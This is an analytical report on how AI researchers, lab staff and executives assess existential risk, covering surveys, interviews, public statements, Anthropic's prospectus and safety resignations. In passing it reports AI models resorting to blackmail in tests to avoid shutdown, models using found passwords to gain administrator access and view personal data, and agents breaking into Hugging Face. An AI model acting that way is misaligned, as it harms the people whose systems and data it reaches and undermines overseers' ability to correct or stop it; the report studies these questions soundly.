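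Some forecasts are also conditional. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several researchers' estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Comparing his estimate with an unconditional one requires knowing how likely he thinks that condition is. If, hypothetically, he gave it a 50% chance and put the risk at 10% with regulation or a slowdown, his overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%, or 40%. As a comment under Hanania's article points out, some optimists may be assuming that governments will ban or restrict the technology, in which case their low estimates are no argument against restricting it.

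Answers to policy questions are no more stable. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace got 34%, the current pace 29% and a slower one 34%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Two years of faster progress and several alarming incidents could easily have changed people's minds. But a question about "frontier" development can get different answers from one about the global pace of AI, and "slowing or stopping" groups people who want a little more caution with people who want a ban. The two results are consistent with a large swing in opinion but can't establish one.

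### How 3% and 10% can both be true

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 researchers with AI papers on a preprint site to take a survey that included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The survey did not ask for probabilities. The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand and put only 3.4% under existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%).

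The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final analysis are 4.3% of those invited, less than half AI Impacts's response rate. The UCL survey covers more people than the AI Impacts survey, but nonresponse is at least as much of a problem.

Its finding that only one in thirty AI researchers worries most about catastrophe seems at first to contradict the AI Impacts survey, in which half saw at least a one-in-ten chance of it.

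An open question measures salience, which is how readily something comes to mind, while a probability question measures credence, which is how likely a person thinks something is. If you ask the owner of an old house what worries her most about it, she may say the damp. If you then ask her the chance of a serious fire while she lives there, she may say 3%, which is a lot for something that could kill her. These answers are consistent, because she deals with the damp every week and rarely thinks about fire.

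The UCL question also allowed only one winner. If every respondent had ranked extinction second, the result would have been 0%.

The AI Impacts survey offers better evidence that the two results are compatible, because the same pool of people answered both kinds of question. About half of them put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. But when asked about specific scenarios over the next thirty years, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% thought so of powerful AI with badly set goals. So the researchers who produced the 10% median were, much like those in London's sample, more likely to be concerned about false information than about rogue AI.

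The 3.4% figure also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. The team had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0% of answers), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One answer under "disempowerment" was about humans eventually losing their power as AI systems grow more capable, which AI Impacts would have counted as part of its worst outcome. Together with the 3.4%, these categories add up to 12%. The true total is somewhat lower, because the team could give one answer up to three labels and some of these people were surely worried about smaller matters. Still, the share whose main worry was AI escaping human control could be two or three times 3.4%.

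A sceptic could argue that anyone who really believed AI had a 10% chance of ending humanity would worry about that more than about misinformation, so perhaps the 10% is a number that people produce when asked and then forget. That may be true of some respondents, and neither survey can rule it out. A future survey could test this by putting the open question and the probability question to the same people, then asking those with high estimates whether the belief had changed anything they did. The UCL result does count against the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it isn't evidence that they consider extinction unlikely.

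Of those surveyed, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was consistent between academia and industry. People in firms were more likely than academics to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), and more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But "industry" here includes anyone at a company, such as a bank or a chip designer, who had put an AI paper online. The team didn't separate out the frontier labs, so the similarity between industry and academia doesn't show whether staff at OpenAI or Anthropic share academics' views.

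The UCL respondents differed more by whether they believed in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. About half thought AGI was inevitable. Of those, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't believe in AGI. The believers were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

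### Tools and agents

Severin Field, then a fellow at a Cambridge programme for AI safety research, studied this division more closely in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses, about 10%. Two-thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics. He asked how far respondents agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. He didn't ask them for a probability of doom.

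The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that someone can switch off a misbehaving one, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the second see advanced AI as closer to an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and they tend to want AGI later or never.

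The clusters are tendencies rather than strict divisions. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a person can think a danger is real and that activists exaggerate it. A lab employee who mocks doomsayers may hold both views.

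Field found that people who knew less about AI safety research also worried less. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them.

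His data support that only weakly. Knowing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated. A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. It could also run the other way, because someone who finds the whole subject silly won't read about it. Field ran a small experiment that bears on this. He gave each participant one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about powerful technology and one an ordinary news article, and then asked for their opinions again. Their views hardly moved, and the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a clear explanation from a leading expert should have done a little more. (The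 abstract of the paper also states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The paper's own breakdown shows that 21% knew it fairly well or better, and that at least 37% had heard of it.)

Safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than the other groups that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. These averages come from very few people. Every figure for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered, and the industry figures fit a group of fourteen. Most of the safety researchers came from Field's own fellowship, and he didn't record how many of his respondents, if any, worked at a frontier lab.

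Field's survey suggests the hypothesis that safety staff and capabilities staff at AI labs disagree about extinction because they picture different things when they hear "AI". Safety staff may picture a future agent, while capabilities staff picture the product they are working on. If so, a joke about doom could mean something different on each team.

### Interviews with people at the labs

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) compares the views of lab researchers and academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven were research scientists at frontier companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The others worked at big technology firms, a startup and nonprofits.

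The interviews covered AI systems that do AI research and whether such systems could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI, ever faster, until it no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, people worried that it would amplify every other risk, and in 17 that laws and institutions would fall behind. Sixteen interviews also contained doubts about explosive growth, so some of the people who were worried also had doubts.

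The interviewers never asked for a p(doom), so those twenty answers should not be read as high estimates of extinction risk. They also sought out people with views on the topic. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops on related themes, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. Of the 182 people they approached, 14% agreed to be interviewed.

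Most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw large obstacles, and people who had left the labs were split. One company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is already nearly good enough at machine-learning research. A PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those will be. Not everyone fit this pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one lab researcher expected gradual change that everybody could watch as it happened.

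Based on older research in sociology, O'Donovan's team expected the people closest to a technology to be the most uncertain about it, and they thought their own results fitted that pattern. In the interviews, however, the people closest to frontier AI were more confident, at least about where it is heading. Both findings could be right if working on a system every day makes people more aware of its flaws and also more impressed by how fast those flaws disappear.

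The participants offered three explanations for the divide. One former lab researcher attributed it to first-hand experience of seeing confident predictions of failure repeatedly turn out wrong. Others pointed to selection, because the academics who leave for the labs are the ones who already believe in the technology. Sceptics pointed to money, since labs answer to investors and gain from exaggerating what their systems will do. A study could test the first two explanations by interviewing researchers shortly before they join a lab and again two years later. Their views should shift after they join if experience is the cause, whereas under selection they would already hold those views at the first interview.

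Participants at frontier companies and universities also differed in how freely they felt they could discuss recursive self-improvement. All those at frontier companies reported regular discussions of it at work, which they said their employers encouraged. One was impressed that leaders raised concerns about it themselves. Participants said that bringing up an intelligence explosion at a university could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and one lab researcher thought an academic could lose funding for it.

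This affects how much an outsider should infer from such talk. If managers approve of it, an employee who discusses the end of human control over lunch may be deeply worried or may just be fitting in. Employees whose colleagues laugh at such talk may be worried and say nothing. The interviewers asked whether these discussions were thought experiments or serious planning, which is what an outsider would most like to know. In the answers that Field and colleagues published, interviewees describe leaders who listen and talk, but give no example of a decision that came out of a discussion.

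Participants were more guarded about companies' conduct. Many expected companies to keep their best research systems for internal use, mainly to protect their lead over competitors and because computing power is scarce. The abstract reports that 17 out of 25 held a version of this view, while the body of the paper puts it at half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer. The quotations are more trustworthy than the counts, partly because the first author developed the categories alone and used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to sort participants into some of them.

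A second set of interviews included more lab staff but was less systematic. The Czech technology site SMARTmania describes a video series in which twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic talk about superintelligence. The series was made by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Irving compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss. A Google DeepMind researcher puts them at 10% or more, a number he himself finds absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong tells viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

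Palisade admits that the group isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were most likely to accept, and safety staff are over-represented. Only one of the twelve came from Anthropic, and he had already left the company. Palisade had so far released 12 of the 22 interviews it had filmed. The videos show that serious people at these companies hold frightening beliefs and will state them on camera under their own names, but not how common such people are.

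### The missing poll of lab staff

None of these studies polled a representative sample of frontier-lab employees. Most didn't even count them.

| Study | People approached | People in the results | Frontier-lab staff among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, fourth wave | 19,874 | 1,580 | Probably under-represented |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | Not separated from other industry |
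| Field | 1,090 | 111 | Not separated from other industry |
| Field and colleagues | 182 | 25 | 7 current, 4 former |
| Palisade's videos, as described by SMARTmania | Its own contacts | 12 released of 22 filmed | All 12, current or former |

A proper poll of lab staff would start with a sampling frame, a list of everyone who could be chosen. The companies have one in their payroll records. An outside pollster would have to assemble a substitute from professional networking sites and the author lists of papers, which would miss many product and policy staff. The July petition by lab employees gives only a rough measure of their opinion.

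With a full list, the poll needn't be large. If 400 people chosen at random all answered, the result would be accurate to within about five percentage points, 19 times out of 20. But to test Samuel Marks's claim that senior staff worry more, or to compare safety staff with capabilities staff, a pollster needs enough people in each group. With 50 senior researchers, the margin grows to about 14 points, and the pollster could easily miss a real difference. The pollster would have to oversample small groups and then adjust the totals.

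The breakdown also threatens anonymity. If a table shows one senior member of a twelve-person safety team with a p(doom) of 60%, colleagues will know who it is. Researchers usually avoid this by not publishing figures for groups below a minimum size. Employees who own valuable shares or fear for their jobs may want more protection than a promise to do this.

An old survey method protects respondents even from the pollster. Each person tosses a coin in private before answering a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you think there is at least a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within thirty years?" They answer yes if the coin lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails, so a yes doesn't prove what they believe. If 65% of all answers are yes, about 50 points of that come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the real share is about 30%. In a survey of 400 people,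 the coin tosses roughly double the margin of error, to nine points.

The questions would need to be worded as carefully as the sample is chosen. The open question should come before any mention of extinction, which could influence the answers. The probability question should then specify an outcome, a time span and any conditions, and at least one version should use AI Impacts' wording so that lab staff can be compared with the rest of the field. Asking staff what they have seen, as well as what they fear, would also be useful, such as whether anyone on their team has delayed a release over a safety problem and what happened to that person afterwards.

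A company could run such a poll within a month, but staff might not trust it, and the company could withhold results it disliked. An outside organisation with access to several labs' payroll lists and a written right to publish would avoid both problems.

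## Public statements by executives and companies

Reporters and legislators have questioned the executives of frontier labs for years, but nobody has polled the staff. The public therefore has a much longer record of what executives say about extinction than of what their employees think. Executives also stand to gain or lose more money and influence from their answers than most of their staff do, so readers need to consider the audience for each statement and what the company wanted at the time.

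### What leaders have said, and to whom

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compiled statements by leaders of the main AI companies about extreme risks. The table lists one remark per company, all from that compilation except Amodei's, which is from Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

| Company | Speaker | Date and occasion | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | September 2025, Axios summit in Washington | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
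| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | 2025, personal blog | Living through the arrival of superhuman AI will feel "impressive but manageable" |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive | October 2023, the *Guardian* | The world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change |
| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | February 2025, AI summit in Paris | "The biggest risk could be missing out" |
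| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | April 2024, technology podcast | Deception by AI is among the "longer-term theoretical risks" |
| xAI | Elon Musk, chief executive | October 2024, summit in Saudi Arabia | 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" |
| DeepSeek | Chen Deli, researcher | November 2025, state-backed conference in China | The end of human work will shake society "to its core" |

The two percentages in the table refer to bad outcomes in general, not specifically to extinction. According to Mint, Amodei's "really, really badly" covered severe misuse and the destabilising of society as well as existential threats. A year later, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gave Amodei's figure as 10–25% and described it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Unless Amodei has narrowed his definition since 2025, the article presents his estimate for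 many kinds of disaster as an estimate for only the worst one. Musk's "goes bad" is just as vague. When he spoke to senators in September 2023 about AI killing everyone, he said only that the chance was "above zero".

Executives speak on such different occasions that it is hard to tell whether their statements differ because of their beliefs or their audiences. The Paris summit allows a closer comparison because two chief executives reacted to the same event. Google's Pichai worried about missing out, while Anthropic's Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency about the risks. Their businesses might explain the difference, since Google had a huge existing business to protect and Anthropic was selling itself as the careful newcomer.

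The Future of Life Institute found that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, but the leaders of its parent company, Google, don't. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, may have done so once. According to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, he told *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. The presenter's voice-over then explained this as a point about disinformation and fake images, but it is unclear whether Pichai meant that.

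Meta's leaders have been the most dismissive. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." in 2024. Zuckerberg has shifted a little. In 2016 he called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, but by April 2024 he said only that nothing built in the next year would come close to posing such a risk. He added that he loses sleep over an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI.

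DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says almost nothing in public, and Reuters has reported that Beijing told the company not to speak to the media without approval. An executive under that restriction would stay silent whether or not he worried about existential risk, so outsiders can't infer anything about Liang's beliefs from his silence.

In May 2023 many of these people signed the same sentence, which gave them no room to adapt it to an audience. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had drafted a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute lists these signatories from the labs:

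- Anthropic: Dario Amodei, its president Daniela Amodei, and the co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah
- OpenAI: Altman, the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the board member Adam D'Angelo
- Google DeepMind: Hassabis, the co-founder Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim
- xAI: the co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, but not Musk

The statement lists no signatories from Meta or DeepSeek. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed it, according to Obsolete. But the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED the next month that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving.

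The statement contains no probability, no date and no promise to act. People who put the risk at 1% or at 50% could sign it honestly, and Ibrahim's later "not zero" is consistent with her signature. The list of names is still informative, because it was easy not to sign and most heads of large technology companies didn't.

### Altman from 2015 to 2026

Sam Altman was talking about extinction before OpenAI existed. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while helping to set up OpenAI, he said in public that AI would probably end the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before it did. He could speak freely because he had no AI company to protect yet, but he also had researchers to recruit, some of whom were worried about the risk of extinction.

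By 2023 ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and Altman's audience included legislators who were deciding whether to regulate it. He warned that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", and wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were existential. He also urged senators to require federal licences and outside audits. A licensing law would also have applied to OpenAI, but the company was ahead of its rivals and could afford the legal costs of complying.

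Altman's tone lightened sooner than people often assume. In November 2023, six months after he signed the extinction statement and just before OpenAI's board briefly removed him, he told an interviewer that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct" and expected "the best world ever". Those remarks are compatible with his signature, since people can take a risk seriously without expecting it to happen. They are much harder to reconcile with his 2015 joke, which is a good reason not to treat the joke as a forecast. His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, specified only one downside, upheaval in the job market.

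In May 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Two years earlier he had asked senators for something very similar, so this is more revealing than any change of mood. In between, Washington had become more interested in beating China, and OpenAI had gained stronger rivals, so a licensing law would have done less to protect its lead. A huge number of people had also used ChatGPT without a catastrophe, which might have genuinely reassured him. Obsolete allows for that explanation but says the reasoning would be a mistake, because a chatbot that mostly does what users want is little evidence that anyone could control a superintelligence.

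In November 2025, OpenAI warned about superintelligence in graver terms than Altman, its chief executive, used that year. The company's statement called the risks potentially catastrophic and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down to study them. In September 2026, Altman backed Amodei's public call for a slower pace. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company had paused some of its training. It was also close to selling shares, and politicians of both parties were alarmed. Altman may have been responding to what the models did or to the politics, but his statements alone don't show which.

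In late 2024, Obsolete argued that leaders play down extinction as their companies grow and have to deal with investors, lawyers and regulators. Amodei seemed to fit this pattern, because he had just published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay about how well things could go. In 2025, however, he became louder about the risks while Altman became calmer. Anthropic was still growing, and its annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. Amodei said that he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful systems came closer. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described AI as a rite of passage that would test humanity as a species.

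Growth doesn't always make an executive more cheerful. Perhaps Amodei was more worried than Altman, but their companies also had different customers. Anthropic earned most of its money from other businesses, which might pay extra for a cautious supplier. OpenAI was best known for an app that ordinary people had to feel comfortable using.

### The charge of criti-hype

The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" to complain about academics and journalists whose criticism accepts a technology's advertised powers and only replaces the promised benefits with dangers. Critics now apply the word to companies that warn about their own products, whose motive is easier to see because they gain if people believe those products are enormously powerful.

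In October 2026, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He thinks technology companies spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the danger of those inventions now serves as proof of the men's brilliance. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed" in news coverage of AI, where reporters assume that the people who build the technology must know best what it will do to the world.

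Even if every executive is sincere, knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an authority on whether a civilisation would survive a superintelligence. That knowledge does help with narrower questions, such as whether the company can reliably control its current models, which staff often understand better than outsiders do.

A more commercial version of the charge is that warnings benefit the companies that issue them. They may attract money, as George Arison suspects Anthropic's warnings do. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Warnings may also attract researchers who fear AI and would rather work for someone who shares that fear. And they may lead to laws that favor the company. A reader's comment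 under Obsolete's article quotes a paper, *Open (for Business)*, on OpenAI's argument that companies shouldn't openly release models above a certain threshold. If legislators agreed, they would restrict competitors who give such models away and endorse OpenAI's account of how powerful its own models are.

Most large technology companies play down the idea that AI is an existential risk. Obsolete reviewed their leaders' public remarks in 2024 and found that Musk was the only current head of such a company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most labs use, told an interviewer that he had never worried about the technology and compared it to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

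This refutes the idea that Big Tech as a whole invented the extinction story to enrich itself, but fear may still be useful to a few companies. A small lab competing with Google needs some way to stand out, whereas a chipmaker that sells to every lab has no reason to frighten anyone.

Defenders also point out that the warnings predate the companies. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, before OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI existed, so he can't have been promoting their products. The timing is good evidence about where the belief came from, but much weaker evidence about why a company keeps repeating it once customers and investors have responded well.

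The third reply is that profit-seeking companies wouldn't invite regulation. Amodei has campaigned against a ten-year ban on AI regulation, and Altman asked for licences. But Obsolete notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which it calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. A general request for regulation is easy to make because the speaker can object to the details later.

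### Telling sincerity from marketing

The useful evidence comes from situations where an executive who is worried about existential risk would behave differently from one who only claims to be. For example, only the worried executive has any reason to support a bill that would restrict their own company more than its rivals. A worried executive should also give the same warning to audiences who dislike it, including investors, friendly politicians and people the company hopes to hire.

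Embarrassing disclosures are better evidence than sweeping predictions. Anthropic disclosed that its models had resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down, and that Chinese hackers had used its models to attack foreign governments. Either disclosure could easily give customers a reason to buy from someone else. But CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* observes that the company's openness doesn't seem to have hurt its business, so even these disclosures may have cost it little.

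Predictions with deadlines also help, because outsiders can check them. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that when critics accused Amodei of exaggerating the danger to benefit Anthropic, he replied that people could verify some of his claims now and that others would "depend on the future". In July 2023 he had told senators that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two to three years. The three-year deadline passed in July 2026. Even this prediction is hard to score, because "could" leaves open how much help from an AI would count.

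Executives' private statements would be even better evidence. An employee at one of the leading companies told Obsolete that they had discussed extinction with "basically everyone relevant" in very private settings, and that the concern was usually genuine. This testimony comes from one anonymous industry employee, but it would count heavily if several people gave similar accounts independently.

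Warnings may also be getting legally riskier. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. The plaintiffs could obviously use years of public warnings to argue that the developers knew. If the courts accept that argument, a cynical executive will have a strong reason to stop issuing warnings, and outsiders should give more weight to warnings from those who continue.

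None of these tests requires an executive to be entirely sincere or entirely commercial. Someone who sells smoke alarms can also worry about fires. Suppose ten people want to start AI companies, five of them sincerely fear the technology, and investors prefer frightening pitches. The five who are afraid get the money. None of them has faked anything, but their fear has still worked as marketing, and the industry has more frightened founders than it would otherwise have had. Ball's account allows for this, since he thinks the companies have come to believe their myth.

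### Extinction in a prospectus

In 2026 Anthropic had to describe existential risk from AI to investors, who could sue. On 1 June it sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) described the draft in September, and the company made the prospectus public on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November.

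According to the key passage, advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run them without enough safeguards and oversight. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a similar sentence with "society" in place of "humanity". Both statements are conditional and concern AI in general rather than Claude in particular.

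Readers disagreed about how alarming the passage was. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot". They were judging the passage by different standards. It is extreme compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with Evan Hubinger's post, which gave a figure and a deadline.

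The length of the warnings shows very little about safety. Anthropic used about 69,800 words on risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, but Mills also reports 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and isn't generally seen as a threat to humanity. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

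They do so because, under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the company's filing misstated something important or left out something important that it had to disclose. Buyers don't need to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that manage the sale can be liable too, unless they show they checked the filing with reasonable care.

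A company can therefore lose a lot of money by leaving out a risk, and including one costs almost nothing. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a court making it refund the whole amount would be equivalent to an expected loss of $81,300. A lawyer who privately thought the idea of extinction was silly would still leave the warning in. Companies worry about lawsuits over something smaller than extinction, such as an accident that halved the share price, and a broad warning about catastrophe helps protect them in those cases.

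The State of AI, a small website, argued before the filing became public that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences until it had to put its views in a document that its officers and directors would sign. This is true of false reassurance, which the law punishes, but not of warnings, because a company rarely gets into trouble for listing too many.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of AI companies whose leaders fear extinction would list it as a risk, and so would 80% of those whose leaders don't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.19, so an outsider who thought there was a 30% chance that a company's leaders were afraid should raise that to about 34% after seeing the risk listed.

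The second figure may be too high, though. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares under the same law in June 2026, and its head had put the chance of AI going bad at 10–20%. Yet Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in a filing. If so, the law can't fully explain Anthropic's warning. It might still explain much of it, since AI was only one of SpaceX's businesses, whereas Anthropic had little else to sell and many employees on record about the danger. Because those employees' statements may have prompted the warning, an outsider who has already counted them shouldn't count the prospectus as fresh confirmation.

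Other parts of the filing are better evidence because they make factual claims that would have serious consequences if wrong. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. According to Nolan, it also acknowledged that the concern about existential risk exists "within our organization". This acknowledgement is more direct evidence about sincerity than a general warning about AI, because it describes what people at the company believe.

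The warning did not put investors off. Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83 and closed their first day at $97.17, as Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports. Extinction would make every investment worthless, so even an investor who fears it has no financial reason to prefer a different company, and the share price is not evidence that the market considers extinction unlikely. But a company can print such a warning and still raise a record sum, so the warning is a poor test of sincerity.

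Amodei went further in a message on the day of the listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz, however, had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve itself.

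Ordinary shareholders couldn't force Amodei to break that promise, because he and the other founders control 50.1% of the votes (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The company's bills are a more likely source of pressure. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, with $69.8 billion due within a year. But it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the sale, so it could cover that year's payments while it delayed a model.

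## Resignations, open letters and testimony by staff

A researcher who resigns over extinction risk gives up at least a salary and sometimes shares, whereas a company loses almost nothing by listing extinction among the risks in its prospectus. A resignation is therefore better evidence of what the researcher believes than an interview is. How much it reveals about the employer depends on what the researcher accuses the employer of doing, and several of the best-known people to resign made no specific accusation.

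### Who left, and what it cost them

| Who, and when | Role | Stated reason | What they gave up | What the charge concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, by 2021 | Researchers and executives at OpenAI | Wanted a company more focused on safety | Their jobs, in exchange for founders' stakes in a rival | OpenAI's direction |
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Researcher at Google | Wanted to speak freely about the risks | His job | Beliefs about AI |
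| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Governance researcher at OpenAI | No longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it neared AGI | Expected to lose his equity, but kept it | Culture |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team | Products had come before safety | His team; he soon joined Anthropic | Culture and resources |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research at Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | His job | Mostly beliefs |
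| Alex Turner, July 2026 | Alignment researcher at Google DeepMind | Google's deal with the Pentagon | His job | A specific decision |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic | Labs are racing to self-improving superintelligence | Unvested Anthropic equity | Beliefs and culture |
| Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026 | Safety researchers at OpenAI | None: OpenAI fired them | Their jobs, involuntarily | Culture, in a letter after the firing |
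| David Robinson, October 2026 | Head of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team | OpenAI takes too little care | His job | Culture |

Most of these charges concern an employer's priorities, which outsiders can't inspect, but Turner's concerned a contract. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that he objected that Google's Pentagon deal set no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had already gathered support from more than 250 employees for a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance with AI, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner answers that those commitments don't bind the company. Anyone who could read the contract could settle most of this dispute, but the dispute is about military use and has little bearing on how DeepMind handles extinction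 risk.

Robinson made a broader complaint, reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He described OpenAI as a company that "has thrived by trial and error", and thought this too dangerous for more capable AI. He wanted AI labs to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. They could both be right, since a company can make these improvements and still move too fast. A record of how often OpenAI had delayed a launch because a safeguard wasn't ready would be more useful than either statement.

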